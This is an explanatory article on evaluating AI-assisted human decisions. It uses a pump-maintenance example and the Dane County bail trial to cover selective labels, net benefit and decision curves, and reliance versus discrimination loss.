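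In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) accept that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice isolates the effect of the advice. But they point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real workplaces show the advice straight away. A plant that finds the extra step a burden could ask for a first judgement on a random fifth of cases.

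### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect set of forms has a gap, because engineers can see whether a pump would have failed only if they leave it running. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. As D'Amour (2025) puts it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that people hope to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors find out for certain who has a disease only among the patients they choose to test.

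Suppose the engineers shut down 100 of the 140 flagged pumps and overrule the AI's recommendation to shut down the other 40. Of those 40, 36 run without trouble and 4 break down. The plant gains nothing from the overrides, even though 90% of them were right, because avoiding 36 needless shutdowns saves £1.44 million and the 4 missed faults cost the same amount.

The 100 accepted recommendations are even harder to judge, because none of those pumps fails. Of these pumps, 41 were faulty, but unless somebody opens them, the plant has no evidence against a vendor who claims to have prevented 100 breakdowns or a sceptic who says all 100 shutdowns were needless.

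Testing the system only on the pumps that kept running would give badly wrong answers. The system flagged 4 of the 9 faulty pumps among those 900, so it seems to catch 44% of faults instead of 90%, and to flag 4% of sound pumps instead of 10%. The plant also can't assume that the stopped pumps were like the flagged ones that ran, because the engineers chose which to leave on partly by listening to them. Of the flagged pumps they left running, 10% were faulty, compared with 41% of the ones they stopped. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has information, such as how a pump sounds, that the records leave out.

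The plant can solve most of the problem by opening the stopped pumps, or a random sample of them. This shows whether each pump was faulty, though not whether it would have failed before its next service. Doctors often can't make a similar check. If they withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast, and nobody learns what would have happened with more time. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, but the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal.

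### The Wisconsin bail trial

A judge who demands cash bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge releases the defendant on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and nine facts about criminal history. For example, a pending charge adds three points towards the score for new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

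The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made the choice of cases essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the trial. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the assessment, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

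The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% of cases where the judge had. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

#### What the trial could measure

In the terms used for the pump, a miss is giving a signature bond to someone who then reoffends, and a false alarm is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have reoffended on a signature bond. The researchers count people as reoffending if police arrest them for a new crime. Imai (2025) gives the counts in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper.

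| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, reoffended | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, did not reoffend | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row shows the misses, which fell by 1.1 percentage points. The false alarms lie hidden somewhere in the last row, but the *change* in false alarms is still possible to work out. Since the choice of cases was random, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either got a signature bond, and is in the second row, or got cash bail and is a false alarm. The two shares must therefore add up to the same total in both groups:

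correct releases + false alarms = everyone who would not have reoffended.

Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so false alarms must have fallen by the same amount. These figures aren't enough to work out how many false alarms there were in either group.

The raw counts therefore imply 1.7 points fewer mistakes when the judge saw the recommendation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant improvement in misses, false alarms or the two combined. That is only limited evidence that the recommendations don't help, because the estimates are imprecise. The paper's supporting information gives a standard error of 3.6 points, so the raw counts are compatible with anything from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5 points more. It also shows that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a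 true difference of 5 points only 30% of the time.

#### The algorithm on its own

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only set limits on the difference between judge and algorithm. When the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's later behaviour showed which was right. When the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody knows which was right. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases (9.4%) in which the judge was not shown the recommendation. If all 89 defendants would have reoffended on a signature bond, the judge was right every time. If none would have, the algorithm was right every time. The true difference lies between these extremes, and the range is narrower the more often judge and algorithm agree.

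The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have caused substantially more false alarms than the judge. The difference in misses was not significant. Which of them did better overall depends on the harm from each mistake, so Ben-Michael and colleagues scored both by

share of misses + ℓ × share of false alarms,

where ℓ is how bad needless cash bail is compared with a miss (the cost ratio turned upside down). The judge was clearly better when ℓ was at least 1.78. Below that the data could not separate them, and at no value from 0.01 to 100 was the algorithm clearly better. Somebody who thinks that a new crime is worse than needless bail therefore cannot conclude from this trial that the judge beat the algorithm.

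The supporting information adds a third policy, never setting cash bail, which did better than the judge when needless bail is counted as more than about twice as bad as a miss. Someone with those values would prefer the judge to the algorithm, but would prefer never setting cash bail to either.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which the judge should follow the algorithm. They required the algorithm to have the lower loss even under the least favourable assumption about unobserved outcomes. Only cases with a warning of violence and fairly high scores for other risks met this requirement, and following the algorithm in those cases reduced the worst-case error rate by just 0.35 percentage points. A rule like this is a sensible protection against an unproven system, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the algorithm, so it would often keep poor existing decisions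 for lack of evidence.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an openly available language model released in 2024, and it too would have set more needless cash bail than the judge. The model was given only the inputs to the points system, without the police officer's account, and had to give its answer before its explanation. Current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about them.

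#### What the full trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from around 40% of the cases enrolled. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the trial. Seeing the assessment moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But reoffending did not change significantly (28% with the assessment available, 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail.

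Griffin and colleagues think it most likely that the assessment distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and that cash bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would reoffend on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If that is right, the interim analysis was too favorable to cash bail, because it counts bail as correct for everyone who would reoffend without it, including people who would reoffend anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

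*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes both possible outcomes into account in a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were harsher than the assessment, and seeing it raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from 18% to 24%. Whether this was an improvement depended on the values the researchers chose. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the more the results favoured showing judges the assessment. The analysis assumes that the researchers had all the information that influenced the judges, which is plausible in Utah because they decided from documents, without a hearing.

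A plant could run its own trial by hiding the recommendation for a random half of its pumps. Engineers who see the recommendations for some pumps may learn what triggers them and apply the lesson to the rest, which would make the system look less useful than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to limit such carry-over between cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to study how judges' responses and the way cases reach them can distort the estimated effect.

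### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a plant knows which of its stopped pumps were faulty, it can score the whole policy with a single figure. *Net benefit* counts the faults caught and subtracts the needless shutdowns, after scaling them down to reflect their lower cost:

net benefit = (faulty pumps stopped)/*N* − (sound pumps stopped)/*N* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of pumps and *t* is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is one-ninth, so nine needless shutdowns cancel one caught fault. Following the AI on 1,000 pumps gives 45/1,000 − 95/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.034. Always shutting down gives 50/1,000 − 950/1,000 × 1/9, or −0.056, and never shutting down gives 0. The AI is therefore worth as much as a system that caught 34 faults per 1,000 pumps with no false alarms. At £360,000 a fault, that is the £12.4 million saving calculated earlier.

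A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, so people who disagree about the losses can use the same chart. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006, and medical researchers use it to compare tests and risk models.

| Threshold | Follow the AI | Always shut down | Never shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.034 | −0.056 | 0 |
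| 20% | 0.021 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.018 | −0.583 | 0 |

Following the AI is the best of the three policies when the threshold is between 0.6%, the chance of a fault in an unflagged pump, and 32%, the chance in a flagged one. At a lower threshold, even unflagged pumps are worth stopping, and at a higher one, even flagged pumps are not worth stopping. The plant manager's range for the cost of a missed fault gives thresholds of about 6% to 17%, so following the AI is best throughout that range. It is not the best policy for the plant with a standby pump, where the threshold is 40%.

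Two systems' curves can cross. A second system that catches 98% of faults but flags 25% of sound pumps scores only 0.023 at a threshold of 10%. It scores higher than the first system at thresholds below about 2.7%, where a missed fault is at least 36 times as bad as a needless shutdown.

The formula uses the true condition of only the pumps that the policy stops, so a plant that stops and opens every flagged pump can calculate the AI's net benefit without inspecting any of the 860 unflagged ones. It can score its engineers' decisions in the same way. When the engineers overruled 40 flags and stopped 100 pumps, 41 of them faulty, their net benefit was again 0.034, which confirms that the overrides did not increase net benefit.

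The basic formula leaves out the cost of running the system and any checks, so the plant has to subtract it. For example, perfect checks on all 140 flagged pumps would eliminate the false alarms but cost as much as 3.9 missed faults, so net benefit would be 0.045 − 0.0039, or 0.041.

### Accepting too often or in the wrong cases

Neither a low score nor the rate at which the engineers accept recommendations shows what they are doing wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. If those are the seven correct ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four correct ones, just four final decisions are right. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because people who accept more advice from an AI that is usually right can become more accurate without getting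 better at spotting its mistakes.

Guo and colleagues add a second comparison to their framework to separate accepting too often from accepting in the wrong cases. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same number of recommendations but picks the best cases. Suppose the system recommends shutting down a pump in 100 cases where the engineers would otherwise have kept it running. Half of the pumps were recently overhauled, and 4% of those are faulty, compared with 40% of the other half. The engineers accept 70 of the recommendations without considering the overhauls.

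| Policy for the 100 disagreements | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always keep running | £7.92 million |
| Always accept | £3.12 million |
| Accept only for the 50 pumps without an overhaul (ideal) | £1.92 million |
| Accept 70, starting with the 50 without an overhaul | £2.40 million |
| Accept 70 regardless of overhauls (the engineers) | £4.56 million |

The engineers lose £2.64 million more than the ideal. Of this, £0.48 million is *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting 70 recommendations instead of 50. The other £2.16 million is *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. To compare experiments with different payoffs, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the extra gain from using the advice ideally instead of following the better of two simple policies, always accepting or never accepting. Here that extra gain is £1.2 million, so the ratios are 0.4 for reliance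 and 1.8 for discrimination.

A manager who noticed only that the engineers accept too often might tell them to trust the system less. If they then accepted 50 recommendations, still ignoring overhauls, the expected loss would rise to £5.52 million.

When reliance loss is the larger problem, the plant can correct engineers' overall view of the system or of the stakes by telling them how often flags prove right and what each mistake costs. To reduce discrimination loss, it can give them information that distinguishes one case from another, such as the date of the last overhaul next to each flag, or separate success rates for overhauled and other pumps. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a measure aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

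They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers too often, but this lowered their performance only a little, and nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting the wrong ones. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at it that even ideal use of their own judgement would have added almost nothing. In the third, people predicted re-arrests. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

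The method depends on comparing the engineers with a fair ideal. If the analyst treats every pump as unique, the ideal decision-maker stops exactly the faulty ones, and the engineers score poorly for lacking hindsight. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped, and reached the same conclusions. A plant should group its pumps by what the engineers could have known at the time, which is another reason to have them write that information down.
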